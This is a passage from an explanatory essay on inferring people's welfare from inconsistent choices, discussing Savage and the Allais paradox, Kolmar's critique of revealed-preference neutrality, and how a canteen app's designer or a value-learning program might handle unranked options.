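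But those aids may change the preference they are meant to reveal. Leonard Savage helped develop expected utility theory, but his first choices in the Allais paradox violated it. According to Infante and colleagues, he found the discrepancy intolerable and resolved it by rewriting the gambles as a lottery with 100 numbered tickets, which made the choices consistent with the theory look natural. Someone who reflected on the original wording might have kept the original choices. The researcher still has to decide which wording gives people the best chance of seeing what they want.

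Nobody can ask people about each of tens of millions of choices, but asking about a random sample of 2,000 would be enough to estimate, to within about 2 percentage points, the share that people don't confirm. Identifying the unconfirmed choices outside the sample would require a model that generalises from it, and Armstrong's pessimistic case, in which a few labelled biases don't generalise, applies there.

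### Hidden assumptions about what is good

Economists who infer welfare from choices often say that they take no position on what people should value. Kolmar (2026), in *The Hidden Objectivism of Revealed-Preference Welfare Economics*, argues that they can't avoid taking one. Behaviour leaves several points open, including what counts as a separate option, which rule people use to choose, and how satisfying a preference relates to what a person experiences. People also choose between things they have never tried. Any method definite enough to rank options has to settle these points. According to Kolmar, this requires claims about what is good for people that don't depend on their own attitudes, even when the method is meant to rely only on those attitudes.

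In the canteen example, a customer who takes whatever is at the front is inconsistent if "cake at the front" and "cake at the back" count as the same option. Otherwise, the customer is consistent and there is nothing to correct. A researcher therefore can't apply Bernheim and Rangel's criterion, which seems to assume very little, without first judging that position doesn't matter to the customer's welfare.

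Kolmar seems right that no method is neutral, but it is less clear that every method depends on claims about what is good for people regardless of what they think. A camera could establish where the customer starts looking, and the customer can say whether position matters to them. When the customer's answers conflict, someone has to make a value judgement about whether the hungry answer or the considered one counts. But that judgement concerns which of the customer's attitudes to respect, and it need not include any view about whether cake is good for them. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, it is a normative assumption. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2026), in *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices*, ask researchers to state such values openly.

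### What a modeller would do with the data

Suppose a canteen app has recorded hundreds of orders from one customer. The customer orders cake 70% of the time when cake is listed first, and 45% of the time when apples are. The app's designer has to decide which snack to list first.

A modeller who follows Rubinstein and Salant would add list position to the choice model. The log-odds of ordering cake are 0.85 when cake is listed first and −0.20 when apples are. Two versions of the model fit this record exactly but imply different preferences. If first place helps both snacks equally, the preference without it is halfway between, at 0.32, which means the customer would choose cake 58% of the time. If first place helps only the cake, the layout with apples first shows the undistorted preference, which is cake 45% of the time, so the customer prefers apples.

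| Position | What the modeller does | Which snack goes first |
|---|---|---|
| Rubinstein and Salant | Models the effect of position and removes it | Cake, if first place helps both equally |
| Bernheim and Rangel, Thoma | Leaves the pair open unless some orders were clearly mistakes | Either |
| Ferreira | Asks the customer which orders to repeat | The one the customer confirms |
| Infante and colleagues | Forecasts orders without inferring a true preference | The data don't settle it |
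| Kolmar | States and defends the value judgement behind the ranking | Depends on that judgement |

Thoma describes another aim Sugden has proposed, which is to rank menus instead of snacks and count a person as better off whenever the menu gains an option. The designer would then keep both snacks on the list and stop trying to work out which is better. This fits the canteen well enough, but the owner of the smart pantry keeps few crisps in the house on purpose and would, by their own account, be worse off with more options.

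If a pair is left unranked, the answer also can't be a reward function, because a reward function either ranks two options or makes them exactly equal. Equal options differ from unranked ones because a small improvement to either would decide between them. If cake and apples were exactly equal, a slightly tastier cake would win. But with the scores in the earlier table, raising the cake's taste from 8 to 8.1 leaves the pair unranked, because the apple still wins by 5.5 to 5.05 when taste counts for half.

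A modeller who accepts Thoma's view therefore needs a set of reward functions, here one for each weight between 50% and 65%, and a program that acts by itself only when all the functions agree. Such a program could replace a biscuit with an apple, but it would have to ask before replacing a slice of cake.
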